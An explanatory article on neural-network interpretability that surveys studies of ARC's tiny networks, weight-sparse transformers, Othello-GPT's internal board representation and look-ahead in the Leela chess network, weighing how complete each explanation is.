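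### The 432-parameter network

The next network that ARC studied closely has 16 neurons and 432 parameters. It takes ten numbers as input and identifies the second-largest 95.3% of the time. Checking regions one by one was infeasible, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable function.

It found two neurons, labeled 2 and 4, that together keep track of the largest number so far. To a close approximation, each time the network reads a number, neuron 2 takes on the sum of the two neurons' previous values. Neuron 4 becomes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. If the list starts 2, 7, 5, neurons 2 and 4 go from (0, 2) to (2, 5) to (7, 0), and their sum goes from 2 to 7 and stays there.

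Three more neurons build on this pair. One compares the latest number with the largest so far. The other two make the same comparison but leave out one particular earlier number. This helps because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the new maximum. ARC extended the idea to all ten positions and designed a network by hand that is 99% accurate, although it needs 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16.

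The analysis went about that far. Most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected to one another, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its own design. Its descriptions of the five neurons are approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complicated ones. ARC could not use these findings to estimate the 95.3% adequately. It has set a public challenge to produce an estimate that matches random sampling, and would regard even that as a major breakthrough.

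Readers took up the challenge in the comments under the post. Martin Keane reported that the network's 16 activations follow a spiral as it reads the list, and wrote that he was "getting close". ARC itself has made progress on a different problem. Its May 2026 paper, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, describes a way to estimate a network's average output without running it. On networks with four layers of 256 neurons, the method beat random sampling, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computing. But these networks were untrained, with random weights. ARC acknowledges in the paper that a practical method must handle trained networks, and is still working on this.

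### Networks built for easier explanation

Researchers can also train networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

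The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, and searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that could do each one. They fixed the activations of everything outside the circuit at their average values. At the same level of error, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

One task was to close quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron responds to quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When the quotation has to end, the attention mechanism uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value.

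Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close a nested list with too few brackets, a failure that nobody had seen before. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

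Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Making the model larger improves both, but the team had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. They expect such models will never be as efficient as ordinary ones, but hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The team analysed only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

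Other researchers have partly confirmed the benefits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the smaller circuits but found a problem with the search for them. He ran the search on a nonsense task, which was to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is", and the same sentence about a girl with "when". It found a circuit of about 30 units that did this with more than 95% accuracy, so a small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the model uses. Drori set the unused activations to zero instead of to their averages, and he thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits.

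### Is ARC's standard too strict?

ARC asks for more than most scientists would. A cardiologist can understand how the heart pumps blood without being able to calculate from its anatomy how often hearts fail, let alone do so with less work than counting patients would take. Similarly, people can understand the bracket-counting circuit even though nobody has counted its bits of surprise. Wu and colleagues, whose own test resembles ARC's, warn that a failed proof is not strong evidence against an explanation. The account by Stander and colleagues contained real discoveries even though its guarantee was 0%, and a good explanation can fail such a test if it is translated badly into mathematics.

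This objection is a good defence of the work on modular addition. Nanda and colleagues described the procedure, showed that the network depends on it and accounted for most of the neurons. Yip and others (2024), whose analysis Wu and colleagues mention, later went some way towards ARC's kind of standard by calculating limits on the error of such networks.

For the 432-parameter network, however, ARC has no account of what most of the neurons do or how they combine to produce an answer, so the explanation would be incomplete even by a cardiologist's standard. The network's task is to find the second-largest number in a list, which ARC points out large language models can do easily. ARC considers full understanding of its tiny networks "practically a prerequisite" for fully understanding language models.

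The strictness also has a practical purpose. Random sampling can show with little compute how often a network is right on ordinary inputs, but 10,000 runs will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million. An estimate derived from the network's structure might catch it. In ARC's experiments on random networks, such estimates had the greatest advantage over sampling for rare outcomes. Strict tests can also expose gaps in an explanation. Wu and colleagues, for example, discovered that theirs did not fit many of their own networks.

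In one respect, though, ARC's standard is lower than what people usually want. Even a well-derived estimate of a loan network's accuracy would not explain why the bank refused a particular applicant. In the solved cases, researchers could also define the task, such as modular addition or finding the second-largest number, exactly before they looked inside the network, so they had some idea of what to look for. They lack that advantage with a loan network because nobody can define a good borrower that precisely.

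## How well is the Othello-playing network understood?

Othello is a board game with rules as exact as those of modular addition, so researchers studying a network that plays it also know the right answers. The network they have studied most, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with about 25 million parameters, compared with 432 in the network that ARC could not explain.

In Othello, two players, one playing black and the other white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares that starts with four discs in the middle. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between itself and another of the player's own discs, and all the trapped discs change colour. A player who cannot do this passes, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

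In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT only on lists of moves. Each game was a sequence of squares, such as E3 then D3, and the network learned to predict the next one. It received no information about the grid, the colours or the flipping of discs.

Most later studies use the version that Li and colleagues trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The best possible prediction for such games gives all legal moves equal probability and illegal moves zero. The network therefore learned to predict legal moves, and it would play no better than someone who picks among them at random.

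The network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time on games outside its training data, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games cannot explain this result. Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that begin with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Finding the board

A person needs to know where the discs are and what colour they are to decide which moves are legal. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's activations. Linear probes, which multiply the activations by fixed weights and add up the results, got more than 20% of squares wrong. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks with an extra layer, got 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer. Nonlinear probes got about 25% wrong on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT,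 so the probes alone do not explain the low error rate on the trained network.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses this information. Suppose it is black's turn and a line on the board contains an empty square, then a white disc, then a black disc. Black can legally play on the empty square because the move traps the white disc. If the black disc were white, the move would trap nothing in that line and would be illegal unless another line allowed it. The team adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output showed a changed disc, then checked whether the network's predictions changed to match.

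They did this for 1,000 positions. Before the edits, the network's predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 2.23 moves. After the edits, the average was 0.22. The team repeated the experiment with boards that no legal game could produce, and the average fell from 1.76 to 0.18. Such boards never appeared in training, so a stored list of familiar games cannot explain this result.

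Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn to map which squares mattered most for a given prediction. These were nearly always the squares that made the move legal. The researchers trained a second version of the network on games between human players, drawn from a collection of about 140,000. In this version many other squares mattered too, as expected if experts' moves depend on the whole position. It also made more mistakes, with 5% of its top predictions illegal, and the probes read its board less accurately.

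### Mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network stores each disc as "mine" or "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white. This explains the failure of the linear probes more simply than the earlier idea that the network stored the board in a complicated form.

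A small example shows why this defeats a linear probe for colour. Suppose that one activation, m, is 1 when the disc on a certain square belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. Another activation, t, is 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. There are four possible cases:

| Player to move | Colour of the disc | t | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 |
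| White | Black | −1 | −1 |
| Black | White | 1 | −1 |
| White | White | −1 | 1 |

A linear probe computes a score of ut + vm + c, where u, v and c are fixed numbers. The score should be positive for both black discs and negative for both white ones. But the two black scores add up to 2c, and so do the two white scores, so 2c would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. A nonlinear probe can succeed because it can in effect multiply t by m, which gives 1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one. A probe that only has to identify whose disc it is can get the answer directly from m.

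Nanda and colleagues used the network Li's team had trained. At the best layer, a linear probe classified 75% of squares correctly when the labels were colours and 99.6% when they were "mine", "theirs" and "empty". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the second set of labels works even in a one-layer version of Othello-GPT.

The discovery also made the board easier to edit. Li's method required several rounds of small adjustments. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "theirs" to "mine" by adding the direction the probe had learned for "mine", which is a fixed list of numbers, to the activations at each layer. This reduced the average error from 2.72 moves to 0.10, about as low as with Li's method. When they erased a disc instead, the error fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

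They take this as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions". A network can predict legal moves without the categories black and white, because the rules are the same for both players, even though those categories seem natural to anyone looking at a board. In his blog post about the work, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda counts the result as a success for the hypothesis that networks store features as directions. He thinks it only slightly strengthens the case that networks trained to predict the next item can learn a model of the world.

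### How much of the board is easy to guess?

Some of the board is easy to work out from the list of moves, so an accuracy of 99.6% is less impressive than it sounds. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, October 2026), a paper by a single independent researcher, measures how much of the board is this easy. Garg trained simple classifiers on summaries of the moves, without computing which discs had flipped.

Always guessing the most common answer was right 46% of the time. A classifier that received only the number of moves so far and the position of the square reached 62%, and one that also received information about the last few moves reached 66%. The best classifier reached 80%. It also received information about whether anyone had played on the square, which player it was, and how long ago. In effect, this describes the board as it would be if no disc ever changed colour.

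Garg treats this 80% as a floor, and asks how much of the remaining distance to 100% a probe covers:

share recovered = (probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

The linear probe for colours scored 74%, below the floor, so its score is no evidence that the network has computed any flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 99% against a floor of 81%, and recovered 92% of the difference. Garg concludes that the network represents the effects of flips, and that the evidence is strongest when the labels are relative to the player.

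The nonlinear probe for colours, on which Li based the original claim, scored 89% in Garg's tests, only 45% of the way from the floor to a perfect score. This probably understates the original evidence. Garg trained his probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li's team used, and he describes his scores as lower bounds. Li's probes were right 98.3% of the time, which would be roughly 90% of the way from the same floor, although the two studies tested on different games.

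The original claim therefore still holds, but most of the reported accuracy was easy to achieve. Garg also points out that the baseline would be higher if the simple classifiers could use rules of thumb for which discs flip. This matters because the network may use such rules itself.

### How does the network work out the board?

Othello-GPT has to work out the current position from the whole list of moves in eight layers. It cannot replay the game one move at a time, as a person would on a board. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need as many layers to do this as the longest game has moves, which is 60.

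Empty squares are easy to detect because a square never becomes empty again once someone has played on it. The network only has to check whether the square appears in the list of moves. The attention mechanism in its first layer copies information about which squares have already appeared. Immediately afterwards, a probe can distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy.

Ownership is harder to determine, because a disc can change hands many times. Nanda and colleagues found some parts of the network that seem to help it do this. Some attention heads, which are separate units of the attention mechanism, pick out only the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others only the opponent's, by attending to every other move in the list. The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. Editing this information changed the predicted moves roughly as it should,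 though less reliably than editing ownership directly.

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study by Jennifer Lin, traces one step in more detail. It describes a small circuit that follows this rule:

If A4 has just been played, and B4 is occupied, and C4 is occupied, then shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) identifies the neuron involved as number 421 in layer 1. The squares A4, B4, C4 and D4 lie in a line that runs in from the edge of the board. When the opponent has just placed a disc on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the new disc has often trapped them against one on D4, in which case all four discs belong to the opponent.

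But the rule can be wrong if the opponent's move on A4 was legal because of a different line and the disc on B4 already belonged to the opponent. The new disc then traps nothing along this line, and if the disc on C4 belongs to the player about to move, the rule shifts the network's representation of C4 in the wrong direction. Other parts of the network then have to outweigh the mistake. Lin suggested that the network might compute the whole board by adding up many such rules, but her case study did not test this.

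Local rules are well suited to the other half of the task, finding the legal moves once the board is known. A move is legal if a straight line from the empty square contains between one and six of the opponent's discs, followed immediately by one of the player's own. There are exactly 960 such patterns for the 60 playable squares, so a program could check them all. As Singh and colleagues recount, Lin and three colleagues found neurons in the middle and later layers that respond to particular examples of these patterns. They confirmed through interventions that these neurons help the network predict the corresponding moves.

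### Describing neurons with decision trees

Singh and colleagues, who include two of Lin's co-authors, automated the search for rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's activation from the answers to a sequence of up to four yes-or-no questions. The questions could be about the contents of a square, the latest move or the discs that move had flipped. A tree might test whether C0 is empty, then whether D1 is "theirs", then whether E2 is "mine" (the team numbers columns from zero).

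The team concentrated on layer 5, the sixth of eight layers, since they count from zero. There, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or about 45%, which the team calls "roughly half". The other neurons may follow longer rules than a tree with four questions can express, or may make sense only in groups.

A tree could predict a neuron's activation without capturing what the network uses it for. To test for this, the team replaced the well-described neurons in several layers at once with the outputs of their trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its performance fell sharply when the team instead deleted the same neurons or fixed them at their average activations.

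A more specific experiment tested whether the neurons function as their trees suggest. For each square, the team chose two patterns that could make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They then deleted all the neurons that, according to their trees, respond to the diagonal pattern. If the trees are right, this should reduce the probability of the move in positions where the diagonal makes it legal, but have little effect in control positions where only the row does.

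The results were clearest for the 48 squares outside the middle of the board:

| Effect of deleting the neurons | Target pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Probability fell below 5% of its original value | 23.9% of cases | 4.0% of cases |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |

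The deletions had a much larger effect on the target pattern, so the trees had captured part of what the neurons do. The paper's abstract describes the effect as roughly five to ten times stronger than in the controls, but this is true only of the stricter measures. The average fall in probability was only twice as large. Even after the team deleted every neuron that the trees linked to the pattern, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability in about two-thirds of cases. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that "there are other prediction mechanisms that we are missing".

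One candidate comes from Jim Maar's bachelor's thesis, which he wrote up in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025). Singh and colleagues describe his finding as global "flip" circuits, which carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones. They say their decision trees do not cover such mechanisms. Maar also uses rules, but of a different form. One is true when a certain number of "mine" discs need to flip in a given direction before the line reaches a particular disc that is "yours". Such a rule is closer to the rules of Othello than Lin's is, because it depends on who owns the discs and what lies at the end of the line.

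The network also seems to have more than one way to reach the same answer. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the 30th move onwards, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, which should not happen if the network always works out the board first. This also happened when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the discs that make the moves legal. They suggest that a simpler method may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But the network still uses the board at that stage. When the team edited the network's representation of the board in late positions, the average error still fell from 1.99 moves to 0.11.

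### A model of the board or a collection of rules?

Li's team presented Othello-GPT as evidence in a debate about what language models learn. Some researchers think such models learn only "surface statistics", a long list of correlations in their training data. Others think the models also learn a world model, meaning an internal representation of whatever produced the data. Othello-GPT's world model would represent the board and how moves change it.

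Othello-GPT has a world model if the term means a representation of the board, because researchers can read the board from the network's activations and change its predictions by editing that representation. But the network may compute the board using many local rules that are each only approximately right, whereas a person who knows Othello applies one short procedure in every direction from every square. Nobody has shown that the network represents the rules of the game in a compact, general form, as a stricter definition of "world model" would require.

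In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) argue that the evidence for a world model is stronger than earlier work suggested. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, each model's next move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary text did not help much, and often made the models worse at Othello when they had few games to learn from.

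Yuan and Søgaard compared the models with one another instead of using probes. They took two models' activations for the same games and looked for a linear transformation that would turn one set into the other. They report matching the activations with up to 99% accuracy, even when the method had no information about which ones belonged together. They take this as direct evidence that the models all learned the layout of the board.

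This shows that different models represent the game in similar ways, but they may not share a representation of the board. The comparison used activations from each model's final layer, just before they are turned into predictions. Those activations might be similar only because all the models had learned to predict the same legal moves. When Yuan and Søgaard asked for two moves in a row, the models trained on all the random games failed in about 3% to 6% of cases. If the second move were as easy to predict as the first, the failure rate should have been about 0.2% at most.

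In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such networks track the board or only the legal moves. Two different boards can have the same legal moves, for instance if they differ only in a disc that no available move depends on. A network that tracks the board should treat the two boards as different positions, while one that tracks only legal moves might treat them as the same.

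The team gives a trained network a new task and looks at how it generalises. They label each possible board 0 or 1 at random, train the network further on a small number of examples, and look at its answers for other positions. They repeat this with many sets of random labels. If the network relies on the board, it should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and often give different answers for lists that lead to different boards. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) describes a related test that requires no further training. It checks whether a network accepts the same continuations after two lists of moves that lead to the same board.

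Vafa and colleagues found that their Othello models tended to generalise according to the set of legal next moves rather than the board itself. They trained their own models on a million games, so the result may not apply exactly to Li's network. It is also consistent with the probe results, because a network's activations can contain the whole board even if the network relies more on legal moves when it learns something new.

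The editing experiments do not rule out this interpretation either, because Li's and Nanda's teams judged each edit by whether the predicted legal moves changed correctly. The experiments showed that the network uses a disc's position when it affects which moves are legal, but not that it uses the rest of the board. That information may be of little use for predicting legal moves, which is all the network was trained to do.

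### Which of the five tests does the explanation pass?

Othello-GPT contains information about the board that a linear probe can read. After Garg's correction for easy guesses, the probe still recovers nearly all of the remaining information. Singh and colleagues also checked whether the network contains a second copy of the board by removing the directions their probe used and training a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is no better than chance, so a linear probe could find no other copy.

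Editing the network's internal representation of the board changes its predicted moves to match the edited board, which shows that the network also uses this representation. Late in the game, the network probably relies on other information as well, but the edits still work.

Researchers understand only part of the procedure. They can explain how the network recognises empty squares and describe what many individual neurons respond to. They cannot yet explain how these neurons, the flip circuits and the attention mechanism together identify the correct owner of nearly every disc.

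Coverage is also incomplete, because the 913 neurons belong to a single layer and the 70% threshold can leave a good deal of variation unexplained even in those. Researchers can describe what the network represents far more completely than how it computes those representations.

The explanation correctly predicted how the network would respond to impossible boards and which moves would lose probability after particular deletions, but the studies do not show that it can predict the network's rare mistakes in ordinary games. When Garg ran Li's network on 1,000 new games, its top prediction was illegal in 34 of 58,992 positions, or about 0.06%. After a pass, which the list of moves does not record, it was illegal 1.3% of the time. This may be because some attention heads tell the two players' moves apart by attending to every other item in the list, and a pass breaks this alternation. Someone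 who knew about those heads could have predicted that passes would cause errors, but Garg did not test whether the heads are responsible.

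## How well are chess engines understood?

A chess engine is a program that plays chess. It has to find good moves, whereas Othello-GPT only has to find legal ones. Even the best human players can no longer beat the strongest engines. An engine explores possible future moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. Engineers still write the code for exploring moves by hand. They used to write the code for evaluating positions too, but the strongest engines now use a neural network for that.

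### Looking two moves ahead

Exploring future moves in this way is called search. Suppose a simple program is playing White and choosing between capturing a pawn with its queen and bringing out a knight. The program tries each move in memory, tries Black's replies, and adds up the value of the pieces each side has lost, counting a pawn as 1 point and a queen as 9.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score for White |
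|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | Rook takes queen | −8 |
| Queen takes pawn | King moves | +1 |
| Knight moves | Bishop takes pawn | −1 |
| Knight moves | Pawn moves | 0 |

The program scores each move by the Black reply that is worst for White. Taking the pawn therefore scores −8 and moving the knight −1, so the program moves the knight. If it had searched only one move ahead, it would have taken the pawn and lost its queen.

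A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead means scoring about 900 positions, looking four ahead means 810,000, and looking six ahead means 729 million. Good programs skip some of these positions. For example, if a program has already examined a knight move and is now considering a queen capture, it may find that the opponent can reply with a rook move that makes the capture worse than the knight move. It can then reject the capture without checking the opponent's other replies, such as a king move.

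Deep Blue and early versions of the engine Stockfish combined this kind of search with a long hand-written formula for scoring positions. The formula covered material and many other factors, including king safety. Modern Stockfish still searches, but a small neural network scores the positions. Engineers trained this network on scores from an earlier version of Stockfish, so it began by imitating a formula that people could read.

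DeepMind's AlphaZero and the similar open-source engine Leela Chess Zero rely on a much larger network. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability and estimates the result of the game. The search spends most of its time on moves that the network rates as likely or promising. In the example, the network might at first give capturing with the queen a probability of 70%. When the search reaches the position after the rook takes the queen, the network's estimate drops sharply and the search shifts to the knight move. After 100 visits, 90 might have gone to the knight move, and the engine plays the move with the most visits. Training then moves the network's original probabilities towards each move's share of the visits, so that its first estimates come closer to the results of the search.

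| Engine | What chooses the lines to explore | What scores the positions | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, early Stockfish | Hand-written rules | Hand-written formula | Both parts |
| Modern Stockfish | Hand-written rules | Small neural network | The search |
| AlphaZero, Leela | Hand-written rules guided by a large network | The same network | The search rules, but not the network's advice |

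Nobody could follow all of Deep Blue's reasoning in a game, even though people could read every line of its code. It searched millions of positions per second when it beat Kasparov in 1997, according to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Chess World*. A person who spent ten seconds on each position would need almost four months without a break to get through a million.

Search provides a kind of explanation that a network alone does not. An engine can display the line of play it expects, and a person can check it against the rules. "The rook would take the queen" is a complete reason for rejecting a capture. Explaining why the chosen move is better than all the others is much harder, because the reason may depend on thousands of lines that end in small differences in score. An engineer could trace such a difference to terms in Deep Blue's evaluation formula, but in modern Stockfish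 or Leela can trace it only as far as the network's output.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, investigated whether its network had nevertheless learned concepts that people use (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). They took some concepts, such as threats and king safety, from the formula that the chess engine Stockfish 8 uses to evaluate positions, and defined 116 more, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

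They then trained linear probes to read each concept from the activations of every layer, at many stages of the network's million-step training. For many concepts, the probes did badly until about step 32,000. After that, their accuracy rose quickly from layer to layer through roughly the first ten of the network's 20 layers, then levelled off. The probes also did badly when given the board itself or the activations of an untrained network, so these concepts were not easy to guess from the position alone.

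Some concepts became harder to read from AlphaZero's activations later in training. The match with Stockfish's score for threats improved at first, then declined as AlphaZero became stronger. In the later layers, the match with Stockfish's material score also declined after about 100,000 training steps. AlphaZero may have replaced these human measures with better ones, or it may have started storing them in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

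McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where a probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In 12 of them, the probe's estimate favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula counts the pieces currently on the board, including a queen that White is about to capture. The activations seem to already reflect the capture.

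These results show which information the network contains, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probes show correlation and not causation.

### Does Leela's network look ahead?

Leela's network plays well even without search. It has a rating above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess when it picks each move after a single pass through its layers. A person would have to think about future moves to play that well. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that the network also uses information about future moves, at least in some positions.

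The researchers studied a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to interpret than most networks of its size. They guessed that the network might store information about a move on the square where the piece lands.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, to concentrate on positions that probably require look-ahead. They also needed to know which future moves to look for, so they kept only puzzles that Leela itself solved and in which the opponent's best reply was clear. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%.

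In one position, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn has to capture it. The capture opens a line to the black king, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues call this the third move because they count each player's turn separately, whereas chess players usually count White's turn and Black's reply as one move.

The team tested which squares mattered by swapping activations. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that had a large effect on Leela's answer but little effect on the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If this made Leela less likely to choose the winning move, the original activations must have contained information that it needed.

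The square of the third move was unusually important. On average, swapping its activations in layer 10 reduced the odds of the correct move by enough that a probability of 50% would fall to 13%. The team expected the altered square and the square of the first move to matter. Among the other squares, even the most important one in each puzzle had a much smaller effect, which on average would lower 50% to only 37%. In the example, the rook has not yet moved to h4, so the square matters because of what could happen there later.

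Information about the third move has to reach the part of the network that chooses the first. Jenner and colleagues found an attention head that helps with this, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12). It often copies information from the square of the third move to the square of the first (from h4 to g6 in the example). The head has 4,096 numbers that set how much each square receives from each of the others. The team set only the number linking these two squares to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this reduced the odds of the correct move by at least as much as a fall in its probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect.

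Other heads seem to compute what a piece could do from its future square. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads that link squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. They tested these heads on puzzles that continue beyond the third move, so that the move had consequences to work out. When the third move was a rook move, for example, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from the rook's future square, except back to the square it would move from. In 60% of these puzzles, the odds of the correct move fell at least as sharply as when a probability drops from 50% to 18%. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

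Finally, the team trained a probe to predict where the third move will land. It compares the network's activations at the first move's square with those at every other square. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a network with random weights.

The experiments therefore show that, in these puzzles, the network contains information about a future move and uses it. They show much less about the procedure it follows. In Filan's interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Jenner said the team could not tell whether the network starts from a checkmate it could reach and finds the move that prepares it, or starts from possible moves and evaluates what follows each of them. He also said that the effects were often large but inconsistent, and that some puzzles showed none. In his blog post about the project, he wrote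 that it had been surprisingly easy to find evidence of look-ahead without understanding much about Leela's algorithms.

### How far ahead?

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to longer puzzles and found information in the network about the fifth and even the seventh move (the player's own fourth move, after three replies by the opponent). The evidence is weaker for later moves. For the seventh, the probe did only slightly better than on a random network, and swapping activations on that move's square had a small effect.

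The mechanism also depends on the type of position. Among puzzles with three moves, L12H12 is most important when the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures the piece that just moved there. When all three moves land on different squares, no single attention head stands out. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected, compared with 47% of the puzzles they started from, so L12H12 is probably less important in ordinary chess than in their experiments. Cruz also found that L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in lines that don't.

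Jenner and colleagues had studied only positions with one clearly best line. Cruz searched for positions in which Leela gives roughly equal probability to two first moves, each with its own continuation. About 600 of more than four million puzzles met his conditions. When he swapped the activations for the third move of one line, the first move of the other line often became more likely, as one would expect if the network weighs the two lines against each other. Some of the results rest on only a few dozen puzzles.

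### Look-ahead or pattern recognition?

Jenner and colleagues avoided the word "search" because it implies comparing several lines of play, and they had not tested whether the network does this. Cruz's experiment provides some evidence that it does. But a commenter under Jenner's post argued that even "look-ahead" may be the wrong description, because the network could have memorised patterns that extend over several moves.

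The knight sacrifice shows how this could work. From many training games, the network could learn that moving a knight to g6 is often good when the black king is in the corner and a white rook can reach the h-file, the column at the edge of the board. It could then learn exceptions one at a time, such as when a black knight guards h4 or a black bishop can drop back to h6 and block the rook. Such a network would use information about h4, so swapping the activations for that square would ruin its answer just as it does in Leela, even though the network never worked through the moves that follow. If the training games had never included a bishop that blocks the checkmate, the network would miss that defence, while a program that looked ahead would find it by trying Black's replies.

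The critic later tested Leela's network on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with only one winning move. The network found the first move in just over half of them. But in the problems with a forced checkmate, it estimated its chance of winning at about 40% when it chose the right move and about 30% when it didn't. It also found the first moves of long checkmates more often than those of short ones. A player who had seen the checkmate would be sure of winning and would find the short ones easier. Jenner replied that the problems may be so hard that the network often gets the first move right by luck. The critic accepted that the results would also fit a mixture of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead.

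Jenner does not think there is a sharp boundary between pattern matching and an algorithm. A pattern may apply to one exact arrangement of pieces, to its mirror image, to any checkmate by a rook or to any trapped piece, and the most general patterns are hard to distinguish from an algorithm. He places Leela somewhere in the middle of this range and points out that some attention heads work in many different positions. Cruz likewise says he cannot tell whether he has found true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

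Knowing whether Leela uses a general procedure or a collection of patterns would help people predict how it behaves in unfamiliar positions. A general procedure should work for any combination of pieces, while a collection of patterns will fail on kinds of positions that were missing from the training games. The experiments on puzzles that Leela solves cannot show which one it uses.

### Right answers that the network discards

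In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied how the network's preferred move changes from layer to layer. They skipped the later layers by feeding the activations from an earlier one directly into the final step that chooses a move. This gave them a separate chess player for each layer, and they held a tournament between them.

| Layers completed | Playing strength (Elo rating) |
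|---|---|
| None | 351 |
| 6 of 15 | 993 |
| 12 of 15 | 1,117 |
| 14 of 15 | 1,670 |
| All 15 | 2,268 |

Playing strength rises quickly over the early layers, barely changes over the middle ones and rises sharply at the end. The last layer alone adds about 600 rating points, a gap at which the stronger player can expect to score about 97%. The kind of move ranked highest also changes. In one puzzle, the early layers rank captures highest. By layer 9 a check ranks highest, at layer 12 a quiet rook move does, and only the final output gives the correct knight sacrifice.

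In other puzzles, the network finds the right move in a middle or late layer and then replaces it with a wrong one. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". They found 8,648 such puzzles using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87% involve a sacrifice and nearly half end in checkmate. In 68% of them, the network replaces the solution with a quiet move.

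The look-ahead mechanism still works in these positions. Probes can read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and blocking the key connection in L12H12 still makes the right move less likely. The training objective didn't cause the mistakes either. When the team ran Leela's training search on these positions, the search gave the right move 93% of its visits on average, so the network would have learned to play that move if such positions had come up in training.

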